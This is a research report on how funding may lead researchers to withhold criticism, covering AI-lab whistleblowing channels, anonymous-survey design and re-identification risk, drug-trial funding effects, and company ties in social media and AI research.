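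Anthropic got full marks for letting investigators exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta got zero. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got full marks for a separate route for complaints about senior executives, and Anthropic got zero. The institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so some of these companies may have protections they have not disclosed.

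A good reporting channel can still be too narrow for most criticism. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first version of the policy that Anthropic made public, which covered suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for testing and safeguarding its models. Reports went to the executive in charge of those rules, or to the company's president if they concerned that executive. An employee who thought the rules themselves were too weak would have had no breach to report.

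Little of what staff have reported through these lines is public. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their systems work, though AIWI notes that Anthropic has informally released some information about usage.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to provide an anonymous reporting line if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to the text on FindLaw, a company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except for any who are accused in a report.

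*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, identifies several gaps. The rules on catastrophic risk cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and outside evaluators. The danger must also be extreme, such as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Covered employees may use the anonymous channel if they report in good faith, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for their belief. If a company identified the sender of a sincere but poorly supported report, that person might have no claim under this part of the law.

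These rules would often not cover a researcher who simply thinks a company's tests are poor, or anyone who criticizes a philanthropy. Federal law offers no specific alternative, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were still discussing proposals in August 2026 in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

The European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to AI developers. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where people who report can answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Early users took a risk because legal protection from retaliation was not due to start until August 2026 (Digital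 Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

People without such a connection have to use a different form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires their identity and contact details. An independent academic who depends on a company for access to its models would therefore have to identify themselves to complain about that company.

### Why a count of complaints is not a rate

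Suppose an open web form collects 30 anonymous complaints about a funder. If 30 different people wrote them, they make up half of a group of 60 potential users, but 1% of a group of 3,000. One person may also have sent 20 of the complaints, which would leave at most 11 authors.

Changes in the number of complaints over time are also hard to interpret. If complaints double from 10 to 20 while the number of people who know about the form grows from 500 to 2,000, the rate has halved from 2% to 1%. People who distrust a channel will not use it, so it may receive no complaints even when there are problems.

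California's official count will have the same problem. From January 2027, the state's attorney general will publish an anonymised yearly summary of reports from covered employees, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. LawAI thinks that "covered" could mean part of a company's safety team or a substantial share of its whole staff, so the same number of reports could mean very different reporting rates. For example, twelve reports would be 6% of 200 employees but 0.3% of 4,000.

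A percentage can mislead if it has the wrong denominator. AIWI warns that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, involved people who had first reported a problem inside their company. But most people report internally first, so this figure alone doesn't show that doing so is riskier. If 75% of all reporters did so, their risk of retaliation would be about six times that of the others, but if 95% did, the risks would be equal. AIWI cites a figure of 75%, but it covers only successful cases.

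Claims that nobody can check are another problem. If investigators can check only 10 of 30 complaints and find that eight are accurate, it would be rash to assume that 80% of the other 20 are too. The people who made those 20 complaints may have left out details to protect themselves or because there were none to give.

### Comparing named and anonymous comments

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by fixing in advance who may comment. Suppose an independent team draws 200 people from a list of researchers and invites each to write their most serious criticism of the funder. The team tells a random half that it will publish their comments with their names, and the other half that it will publish theirs anonymously. It gives the anonymous half single-use codes so that nobody can comment twice, and keeps no record of who received which code.

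Before publishing anything, the team removes names, job details and remarks about anonymity from the comments and shuffles them. Raters then score each comment from 0 (no criticism) to 4 (the funder is doing serious harm) without knowing which half it came from. The team counts a score of 3 or 4 as a serious criticism.

| Hypothetical result | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 100 | 100 |
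| People who commented | 30 | 60 |
| Serious criticisms | 12 | 24 |
| Serious criticisms as a share of comments | 40% | 40% |
| Serious criticisms as a share of people invited | 12% | 24% |

Anonymity brought in twice as many serious criticisms, because many people who had to sign wrote nothing. Comparing only the submitted comments would suggest that anonymity made no difference, so the team should divide the number of serious criticisms by the number of people invited. Calculated this way, the difference is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. Inviting 400 people would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

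If everyone who would sign a serious criticism would also make it anonymously, half of the anonymous critics would have kept quiet under their own names. That 50% is close to the withheld-criticism rate, but it leaves out people who stayed silent even when offered anonymity, perhaps because they did not believe the offer. It also includes people who dislike publicity for reasons unrelated to a penalty. Repeating the experiment with a comparison organisation would help with the second problem. If anonymity raised serious criticism of that organisation by 5 points, only about 7 of the 12 points would be specific to this funder.

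The raters should also guess which half each comment came from. If they can often tell, their scores may reflect what they think of anonymous critics rather than what the comments contain.

### Finding the author in a small field

Removing names from a survey may not hide who the respondents are. Suppose a survey of 400 researchers records five roles, ten countries, four main funders and three levels of seniority. These make 5 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 600 combinations. If researchers were spread over them at random, each would have a (599/600)³⁹⁹, or 51%, chance of being the only person with their combination, so about 206 of the 400 would have a unique one.

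Real researchers are concentrated in certain countries and under certain funders, so anonymity protects some much better than others. Suppose half of them work in the United States, a fifth in Britain and the rest evenly across eight other countries. Suppose also that 70% share one main funder, the other three funders split the remainder equally, and these traits are unrelated. About 106 people would then be the only one with their combination of traits. They would include only 8% of those in the United States, but 62% of those in the eight other countries.

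A written comment adds further clues. If two grantmakers and one grantee attended a meeting, the grantmakers will know who described it.

Language models have made it cheap to identify people from their anonymous posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. The agent could search the web and had a description of each user based on their posts, without names or direct links. It identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost $1–4. These users had linked their accounts to their professional profiles, so they were probably much easier to find than people who try to hide.

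Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on people who had expected some privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The team tried the agent on 33 who had discussed their past research, and judged that it identified nine (27%) and got two wrong. In an earlier attempt, Li had identified six of 24. Nobody could fully verify these matches, and with only 33 interviews, sampling error alone puts a range of roughly 15–44% around the 27% figure.

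Anonymous critics of an AI safety funder may be easier to identify than these scientists were. The agent had to search the open web, whereas a funder could compare a comment with the applications, reports and emails it already has from a few hundred grantees. Newer models will probably also be better at this than those available in early 2026.

Wrong guesses also do harm. When the agent named the person behind a Hacker News account, it was wrong about one time in ten. A funder that acted on a wrong guess could penalise a grantee who had written nothing, so researchers who know this have reason to fear other people's anonymous criticism.

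### Protections that still work

The simplest protection is to collect less information about each respondent. In the clustered example, a survey could record only whether someone does technical work, whether they live in the United States, Britain or elsewhere, and whether the dominant funder is their main one. That leaves 12 combinations instead of 600. If 60% of researchers do technical work, the smallest group would be the roughly ten people in Britain who do non-technical work and have a different main funder. However, the survey could no longer compare junior researchers with senior ones.

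A team might set a minimum group size and publish no results for groups of fewer than ten, but the rule fails if readers can work out the missing figure by subtraction. If a report says that 14 of 40 grantees withheld a criticism, including 9 of the 35 outside Britain, readers can work out that all five grantees in Britain withheld one. The team has to check every published total against the others, and it should also watch for larger groups in which everybody gave the same answer.

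A trusted third party, such as a university researcher with no grants from the funder, needs to paraphrase written comments. The paraphraser has to remove descriptions of the project as well as change the writing style. Li identified scientists by matching their descriptions of projects to published papers, and a reworded description could still match. For example, "the funder cut our interpretability budget after our March report" could become "a funder reduced a grant after an unwelcome finding".

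The second version is safer but much harder to check. The third party can partly make up for this by examining the evidence before removing the details, then publishing a note such as "I have seen emails that support this account". This requires the author to trust the third party with their identity. Some authors will be unwilling to do that, and a court might be able to force the third party to reveal who the author is.

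### Unfair attacks

Anonymity also protects people who lie or exaggerate. A rejected applicant could invent a story about a grantmaker, or a rival could try to damage a nonprofit that competes for the same grants. Readers cannot allow for an unknown writer's motives, and the target cannot question the writer. In a field of a few hundred people, a false accusation could hurt a junior grantmaker's reputation for years.

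Defenders of anonymous criticism can reply that requiring signatures is also unfair. People with tenure or savings can sign with little risk, as can anyone offering praise, so signed comments will make a funder look better than its grantees think it is. And whether an argument that a funder's strategy rests on a mistake is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it.

The second reply does not help with accusations about what someone did in private, where the author's credibility is most of the evidence. These accusations need stricter treatment than criticism of a strategy. Before publication, a third party should know who the author is, look at any documents and give the accused a chance to respond. A forum post provides none of these checks, while a reporting line with a secure inbox at least lets investigators ask questions.

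The experiment with named and anonymous comments could also test how common unfair attacks are. Besides severity, raters would score how well the author supported each comment and whether it attacked a person. If the 24 serious anonymous criticisms were as well supported as the 12 signed ones, the funder would have little reason to dismiss them for being unsigned.

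## How the effects of drug-company funding were measured

Surveys and anonymous comments capture only what researchers choose to reveal. Medical researchers have mostly studied the influence of money by comparing publications funded by drug companies with publications that aren't. A systematic difference between the two is called a funding effect. Analysts can look for a funding effect without asking anyone about their fears, but fear is only one possible cause.

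### Sorting trials by sponsor

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) describes the usual method. An analyst picks a disease, a class of drugs or a type of medical device and collects the clinical trials on it. Most trial reports name their funders, so the analyst can separate company-funded trials from the rest. People then read each report and record whether the results favour the product and whether the authors' conclusions do. Trials of similar treatments tend to measure the same outcomes, which often makes it possible to pool their results.

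If 76 of 100 company-funded trials favour the product and 60 of 100 independent trials do, the risk ratio is 0.76/0.60, or 1.27. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which divides favourable trials by unfavourable ones in each group, then divides the company-funded result by the independent one. In this example it is (76/24)/(60/40), or 2.1. Both ratios describe the same 16-point gap, so anyone who reads an odds ratio as a risk ratio will greatly overestimate the effect.

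Researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) covers 75 papers, which compared more than 8,000 trials by Sismondo's count.

| Company-funded studies compared with others | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
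| Conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |
| Blinding is satisfactory | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |

Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The range for harms is so wide that company funding could make favourable findings a third less common or nearly three times as common.

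The company-funded studies assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). A reader who checked only these usual measures of quality would have missed the funding effect.

The row on agreement is the most relevant to withheld criticism, because authors interpret their results in their conclusions. If conclusions matched results in 90% of independent studies, a risk ratio of 0.83 would mean that they matched in about 75% of company-funded ones.

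The results of this review and an earlier one are closer than their headline numbers suggest. The earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003), reported a much larger figure, an odds ratio of 4.05 for outcomes that favoured the sponsor. If 60% of independent studies were favourable, that odds ratio would mean 86% of company-funded ones were too, which is a risk ratio of 1.43.

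In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined 600 highly cited trials. Companies were the only funders of 303 trials and co-funded another 106. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 (92%) and 85 of the 106 (80%), an odds ratio of 2.9. At the 80% rate, the trials funded only by companies would have had about 36 fewer favourable conclusions.

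Both groups had company money, so this comparison can't show what independent researchers would have concluded. The group with only company funding also had a smaller share of Covid-19 trials, which favoured the sponsor less often than other trials did (79% against 90%). Heavily cited trials are also an unusual sample, since doctors probably cite trials of successful new drugs more than trials of failed ones. Siena and colleagues wrote that their results "do not necessarily prove industry bias".

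### Do companies simply test better drugs?

A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so a company has good reason to abandon weak drugs early. If companies tested 100 drugs and 70 worked, public bodies tested 100 and 55 worked, and everyone reported their results honestly, the risk ratio would be 70/55, or 1.27. Cochrane's figure for effectiveness, also 1.27, could therefore arise without any bias.

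Sismondo argues that the gap must mean company funding biases trials, because there is no reason for independent funding to push results in any consistent direction. This doesn't answer the objection, because honest companies with better drugs would produce the same gap. Independent researchers may also be biased, since a striking result helps a career. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent researchers reported larger benefits in animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. The company-funded studies still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though chance could explain that difference.

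The best way to settle the dispute is to compare trials of the same drugs under different funders. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) did this for antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth paid for, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. With so few trials in the second group, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time, so Oostrom repeated the comparison for many pairs of drugs.

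The calculation for one pair, paroxetine and a placebo, went as follows:

| Patients who responded | Paroxetine | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine's maker involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Paroxetine's maker not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The maker's involvement was therefore associated with a 14-point larger benefit. Subtracting the placebo rate matters because patients in the sponsored trials improved more whether they took the drug or the placebo.

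Oostrom found that across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved than when it was tested against the same rival drug without the maker's involvement. The study also found that companies test more effective drugs, as their defenders say, and compare them with weaker ones. Both tendencies exaggerate the effect of funding in simple comparisons of company-funded and independent trials, but neither can explain the 49% difference, which comes from comparing trials of the same pair of drugs.

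Timing could explain a little of the effect. Companies run more of the early trials, and a drug that reached the market partly through lucky early results will tend to look worse later. When Oostrom allowed for how long each drug had been approved, the effect fell by about a fifth. The finding applies mainly to antidepressants, because the result for antipsychotics alone could have been due to chance.

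Studies of reviews also avoid the problem that companies may fund trials of better drugs, because reviewers of the same subject have much the same evidence. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, as did 15 of the 23 without industry money. All four funded by competing industries, such as sugar producers, reached unfavourable conclusions. The numbers are small, and Mandrioli and colleagues counted "inconclusive" as favourable. But better products would not easily explain why the industry-funded reviews reached opposite conclusions depending on which industry paid.

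### Weak rivals and easy tests

Drug companies can influence a trial before it has any results. They can test a new drug against a placebo instead of the best existing treatment, or against a rival drug at an unsuitable dose. They can also run a non-inferiority trial, which tests only whether the new drug is worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* found that 55 of 57 company-funded trials that tested for non-inferiority or equivalence gave the result the sponsor wanted. Company funding was associated with favourable findings even after allowing for this type of design (odds ratio 2.8).

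What a drug is tested against can make a funding effect hard to interpret. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of company-funded trials met their main goal, compared with 67% of the others. The gap was 14 percentage points among trials against an active drug and nine among trials against a placebo or no treatment. Chance could explain either of these smaller gaps, but only 37 trials lacked company funding, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

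The results would favour the company even if no researcher self-censored. The company chooses a question whose answer is likely to favour its drug, and the researchers may report that answer honestly. An academic would be self-censoring if they noticed that the rival drug was a poor choice for comparison and kept quiet to stay on the project.

### Missing and rewritten trials

A company that wants its drug approved in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. Researchers can compare those files with medical journals to find results that were not published. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, did this for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files on one of them, vilazodone, contained seven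 trials. Journals published both positive trials but none of the five negative ones, so a doctor who relied on journals would have seen only positive results.

Journal articles presented other trials more favourably than the FDA did. The FDA judged two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine negative, but the journal version reported statistically significant benefits. This is selective reporting, in which authors emphasise the outcomes or analyses that came out well.

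Oostrom estimated how much of the funding effect missing trials could explain. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in the data, so perhaps four trials took place for every one with known results. Filling in the missing trials on that basis removed between about 50% and 90% of the effect, depending on the assumptions. The estimate relies heavily on the 77 unpublished trials whose results Oostrom could find, and the trials whose results remained unknown may have been different. Recorded features of the trials, such as dose, length and the patients' age, explained only about 4% of the effect. This estimate was also very uncertain, and companies may have used design features that nobody recorded.

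According to Sismondo, companies and their contractors design, run, analyse and write up most company-sponsored trials, and the academics named on the papers often have little chance to contribute. Unpublished results should therefore not be taken as a sign of widespread self-censorship by academics. A company that shelves a trial run by its own staff is withholding its own data, which is different from suppressing research by stopping an outside researcher from publishing.

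Self-censorship could still account for some of the missing papers. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) cites a study of research presented at a gastroenterology conference but never published. In 156 of 206 cases (76%), the researchers had never submitted a paper to a journal. Some may have worried about upsetting a sponsor, but others will have lacked time or thought that no journal would want a negative result, and counting papers can't distinguish between these reasons.

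### Contracts and friendly researchers

Contracts give companies a more direct form of control. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the plans of 647 trials with company involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 plans that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company a right to reject or review papers. Kasenda and colleagues counted these two rights together because the wording was often unclear, although a right to reject a paper gives a company much more control than a right to review it.

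A company's right to block papers makes suppression possible, but does not show how often the company used that right. The company may rarely need to, because researchers who know the sponsor will read a draft may first remove anything it would dislike. A study of contracts would not detect this self-censorship.

Two surveys of American life scientists come closer to measuring self-censorship. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the earlier survey, 20% of more than 2,000 scientists had delayed a publication by over six months. Of those, 28%, or about 6% of all the scientists, had done so to slow the spread of "undesired results". In the later survey, from 2006, 5% of scientists with industry funding reported such a delay, compared with 1% of those without.

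The four-point gap is some of the most direct evidence that company money makes academics hold back unwelcome findings. However, the earlier survey's designers meant the category to include both self-censorship and delays imposed by sponsors, so the two can't be distinguished in the answers. The question also missed researchers who never wrote the paper.

Companies can choose to fund researchers who already agree with them, and those researchers may never feel any pressure. A former drug-company executive told Fugh-Berman that it helps a company to "selectively support particular researchers whose point of view supports marketing goals". This anonymous remark is weak evidence of how common such selection is, but Fugh-Berman also describes a pattern that selection could produce. Some scientists suspected that drugs for anaemia in cancer patients helped tumours grow. In laboratory studies,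 24 of 42 independent teams found that the drugs changed how cells behaved in ways that might promote cancer, while none of the seven teams with money from the manufacturers did. If those seven teams had been as likely to find such changes as the independent teams were, there would be about a 0.3% chance that none of them would.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the results, but the cause could have been selection, self-censorship, different experiments or the fact that some of the researchers worked for the manufacturers. Funders can also influence which questions researchers study. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)* describes this influence as well documented for the food, tobacco, gambling and drug industries. Comparing published answers to the same question would not detect it.

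### The case of Nancy Olivieri

Statistics on thousands of trials show little about what happens to a researcher who brings a sponsor bad news. The best-known example is Nancy Olivieri, a specialist in inherited blood diseases at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. She was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes the excess iron that builds up in patients who need regular transfusions. The next stage of testing cost more than she could raise without a company, so in 1993 she and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract with the drug manufacturer Apotex. The contract let Apotex control the release of the data for a year after the trial ended, which the University of Toronto's policy allowed at the time.

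*The Olivieri Report*, from an inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers, describes what followed. In early 1996, Olivieri found signs in a second, longer trial that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disputed this, but the hospital's ethics board told her to inform the patients. When she prepared to do so in May, Apotex stopped both trials and warned her of legal action if she told patients or anyone else. The company said it "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients". The contract for the longer trial had no confidentiality clause.

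In February 1997, Olivieri found a second and potentially more serious risk, that the drug might worsen scarring of the liver. Apotex sent further warnings, but she told her patients and the regulators. According to CAUT, neither the hospital nor the university gave her effective support until early 1999. During the dispute, the university was negotiating with Apotex for a donation towards a research centre costing about $92 million. It would have been the largest donation in the university's history. Koren published findings that the drug was safe and effective, but did not disclose that Apotex was still funding his research. He also sent colleagues and the media anonymous letters disparaging Olivieri and her supporters.

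This was attempted suppression. Olivieri did not censor herself about the risks, though CAUT found that the legal threats sometimes substantially impeded her. The threats could still have led others to censor themselves. A junior doctor who watched the hospital's response would have learned that reporting a risk could bring years of legal trouble with little help from an employer. Nobody knows how many researchers kept quiet for this reason, because their silence would have left no dispute for an inquiry to investigate.

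In another such dispute, Boots Pharmaceutical tried to stop a University of California team from publishing evidence that its thyroid drug was no better than generic versions. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes how the maker of an HIV vaccine failed to block an unfavourable paper through a legal claim, then demanded $7–10 million from the lead investigators and their universities. Cases like these show that researchers' fears can be reasonable, but they can't show how common such threats are.

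### What registries and disclosure changed

In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began to publish trials only if researchers had registered them publicly before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law required results to be reported for many trials. Registration lets outsiders see when a trial hasn't been published, though it can't force anyone to write a paper.

Reporting has improved since then. Turner and colleagues found that journals accurately reported 11% of the negative trials of older antidepressants and 47% of those of newer ones. Publication exaggerated the older drugs' benefit by 0.10 on a standard scale of effect size, and the newer drugs' by 0.05. The 47% represents only seven of 15 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. The newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them easier to publish.

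Oostrom likewise found that the funding effect was smaller after 2005, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Registration probably contributed to the reduction, but attitudes to openness were changing at the same time. The 2007 law may have had less effect than its text suggests, since estimates put compliance below 50% and the authorities had not fined anyone by 2020.

Disclosure rules have had a more limited effect. Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting trials, authors should name every funder and describe its role in the design, analysis and writing. The names are often reliable, and in the study of biologic drugs, the declared funding matched the registry in all 154 trials that could be checked. Statements about the funder's role are less reliable. Kasenda and colleagues found 25 papers whose authors implied they had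 been free to publish, but for 18 of these the trial plan gave the company some control. Disclosure lets analysts sort trials by sponsor, and some doctors discount company-funded work, but it doesn't remove the sponsor's influence.

### How far the comparison with AI safety holds

A study of AI safety could borrow the basic method, but it would lack much of what made the method work for drugs.

| | Drug trials | AI safety research |
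|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Shared scales, such as the Hamilton score that 85% of Oostrom's antidepressant data used | Teams often design their own tests, and many papers contain arguments instead of measurements |
| Favourable result | The sponsor's drug works or is safe | Depends on whether the funder sells AI, fears it or owns shares in it |
| Record of unpublished work | Registries and FDA files | No general registry and no regulator with a full set of results |
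| Declared support | Guidelines cover money, supplies and the funder's role | Practice varies, and a grant's original donor may not appear |
| Control of the work | Often the company or its contractors | Company staff, or grantees who write their own papers |

The biggest practical difficulty is that AI safety has plenty of papers but few that measure the same outcome. An analyst would need about 130 comparable studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 76% and 60% in the earlier example. If company researchers study monitoring and independent researchers study dangerous abilities, a difference in their conclusions may have nothing to do with who funded them.

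Unpublished work is almost as serious a problem. Turner and colleagues needed the FDA's files to learn that vilazodone had five negative trials. An AI company can run ten internal tests and publish only the three most reassuring, and outsiders may have no record of the other seven.

AI safety researchers can also receive support that a funding statement leaves out. Kasenda and colleagues counted a trial as having company involvement even if the company supplied only the drug. The AI equivalent would be free computing or early access to a model, so a study that sorted papers only by grants would classify some very dependent evaluators as independent.

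The comparison fits best when AI companies assess their own models. As in a drug trial, the company owns the product, employs many of the authors and can decide what they publish. The drug record is a good reason to be cautious about favourable conclusions from such work, even when the methods look sound. It does not show how much to discount them, because the 27% and 49% figures come from different comparisons and from a market with its own rules.

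A philanthropy has no product to defend, and if it thinks AI is dangerous, its grantees may face more pressure to find dangers than to play them down. An analyst would therefore have to measure criticism of the funder separately from criticism of AI companies. An analyst who coded papers only by whether they favoured AI companies might find these grantees unusually critical and conclude that they felt free to speak, when they could still be afraid to criticise the philanthropy's own strategy.

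Most of the drug industry's methods of influencing results also depend on controlling the research. A philanthropy that lets its grantees design their own studies and write their own papers cannot pick a weak rival drug to test against or quietly shelve a trial. It can still choose researchers whose views it likes, and its grantees can still censor themselves. The overall effect of funding might therefore be much smaller than in medicine, with self-censorship making up a larger share of it.

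Donors who hold shares in AI companies fall between these two cases. They don't run the research, but its findings can cost them money. If a donor has $5 billion in a company and a critical report lowers the share price by 0.1%, the donor loses $5 million, which may be more than the grant that paid for the report.

Such a donor might also welcome criticism of a rival company, just as the sugar industry had reason to welcome bad news about sweeteners. Oostrom found an effect of 83% when comparing trials with different industry funders, and 39% when comparing company-funded trials with unsponsored ones. A study of AI safety should therefore record which company a donor has shares in and which company each paper criticises, because opposite biases could cancel out if all industry money were put in one category.

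## Comparing what funded and independent AI researchers publish

AI safety papers seldom measure the same outcomes, so an analyst would have to compare which subjects funded and independent researchers choose and which organisations they criticise. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI safety. The closest precedent comes from social media research, where companies also own the product, pay some of the researchers and control most of the data.

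### Undeclared ties in social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers looked for disclosable ties, meaning the past jobs, grants or collaborations with a company that authors must declare under a journal's rules.

For each of the 1,210 authors, the researchers recorded every year in which that person worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from one of them, or wrote a paper with its staff. The data came from OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and from the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. The researchers checked every job and grant by hand. They counted a paper as tied to a company if at least one author had such a link within the journal's time limit, which is three to five years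 depending on the journal.

| What the paper had | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| An author employed by industry | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| Any tie that a reader could find in the paper | 20% |
| A disclosable tie, according to public records | 49% |
| A tie through an author, editor or reviewer (estimate) | 80% |

Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

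Only 21% of authors had ties, but 49% of papers counted as having them because one tied author was enough. If ties were spread at random, a team of three would have a 51% chance of including at least one tied author. But company support was concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for 79% of all the years of support. The most prominent authors, who had written six or more of the papers, almost always had ties.

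The 80% figure assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble those who agreed to be named. On 194 papers, or 66%, at least one author or editor had ties. For the other 101, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated reviewers' ties from 82 named reviewers, 30% of whom had recent ties. If each of the 101 papers had two such reviewers, the chance that at least one had a tie would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%. That would add about 52 papers and bring the total to 83%, close to the 79.9% from the team's own model. But reviewers who agree to be named may be unusual. If only 15% of the anonymous ones had ties, the total would be about 75%.

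All these figures treat weak and strong ties alike. A reviewer who wrote one paper with a Google engineer three years ago counts as much as an author on Meta's payroll. On the other hand, public records miss many ties. When the team checked editors' CVs, only 14% of the years of company funding listed there appeared in public records.

The team also sorted the papers into five subjects by the sources they cited in common. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, where harm from a platform's design would probably show up. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blames users.

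Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that they cannot identify the cause. Companies may have changed what researchers wanted to study, or may have chosen researchers who were already interested in misinformation. Famous researchers may attract company money, or the money may help make them famous. A psychologist who studies false headlines because they interest her is not withholding criticism of Facebook's algorithm. The study also compared the topics researchers studied, not their conclusions on the same topic, so it can't show whether authors with company ties softened what they wrote.

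### Company ties in AI research

Similar studies of AI have used simpler measures. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They counted a paper as having a conflict of interest if at least one author listed a company affiliation. Overall, 28% of the papers met this definition, as did more than a third of those from 2024. Fewer than 3% of the papers had only company authors, so most of the conflicts were in teams with both company and non-company authors.

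Readers can see this kind of conflict because papers list their authors' affiliations. But affiliations reveal only a small part of a field's ties. In the social media sample, 8% of papers had an author from industry and 49% had some tie, so counting affiliations would have missed about five-sixths of the tied papers.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of all the papers and 11% of those on language processing. At the two language conferences that both teams covered, about a third of papers since 2000 had a company author. The periods differ, but the gap is large enough to show that a field can look three times as dependent on companies when measured by authorship as when measured by acknowledged funding.

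Gnewuch and Ruas also examined whether company-funded researchers mainly cite one another. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded work two percentage points more than papers in general did, a difference Gnewuch and Ruas call moderate. The tendency to cite papers from the same funding group was even stronger among papers with public or charitable funding and among papers with no funding. Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, averaging 4.8 years old compared with 5.0 for unfunded papers. Neither result is much evidence that company money closes researchers off from criticism.

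The larger problem for AI safety is that Gnewuch and Ruas put public and non-profit funders in one group, so a researcher who depends entirely on Coefficient Giving would count the same as one with a government grant. Both measures can also miss ownership. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe an article by 17 academics that called for strong evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. Five of the academics had company roles that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta and the others had co-founded technology companies.

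Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, come closest to comparing company and independent work on safety. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They then searched all the papers for words related to risks from products already in use, such as misinformation, medical errors and addictive design. They found that only 4% of company papers dealt with such risks, and concluded that companies severely neglect them.

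But universities did little better, at 6%, and most of the difference comes from two subjects:

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy, including false statements by models | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Finance, advertising, hiring, copyright and disclosure | 1.5% | 2.0% |

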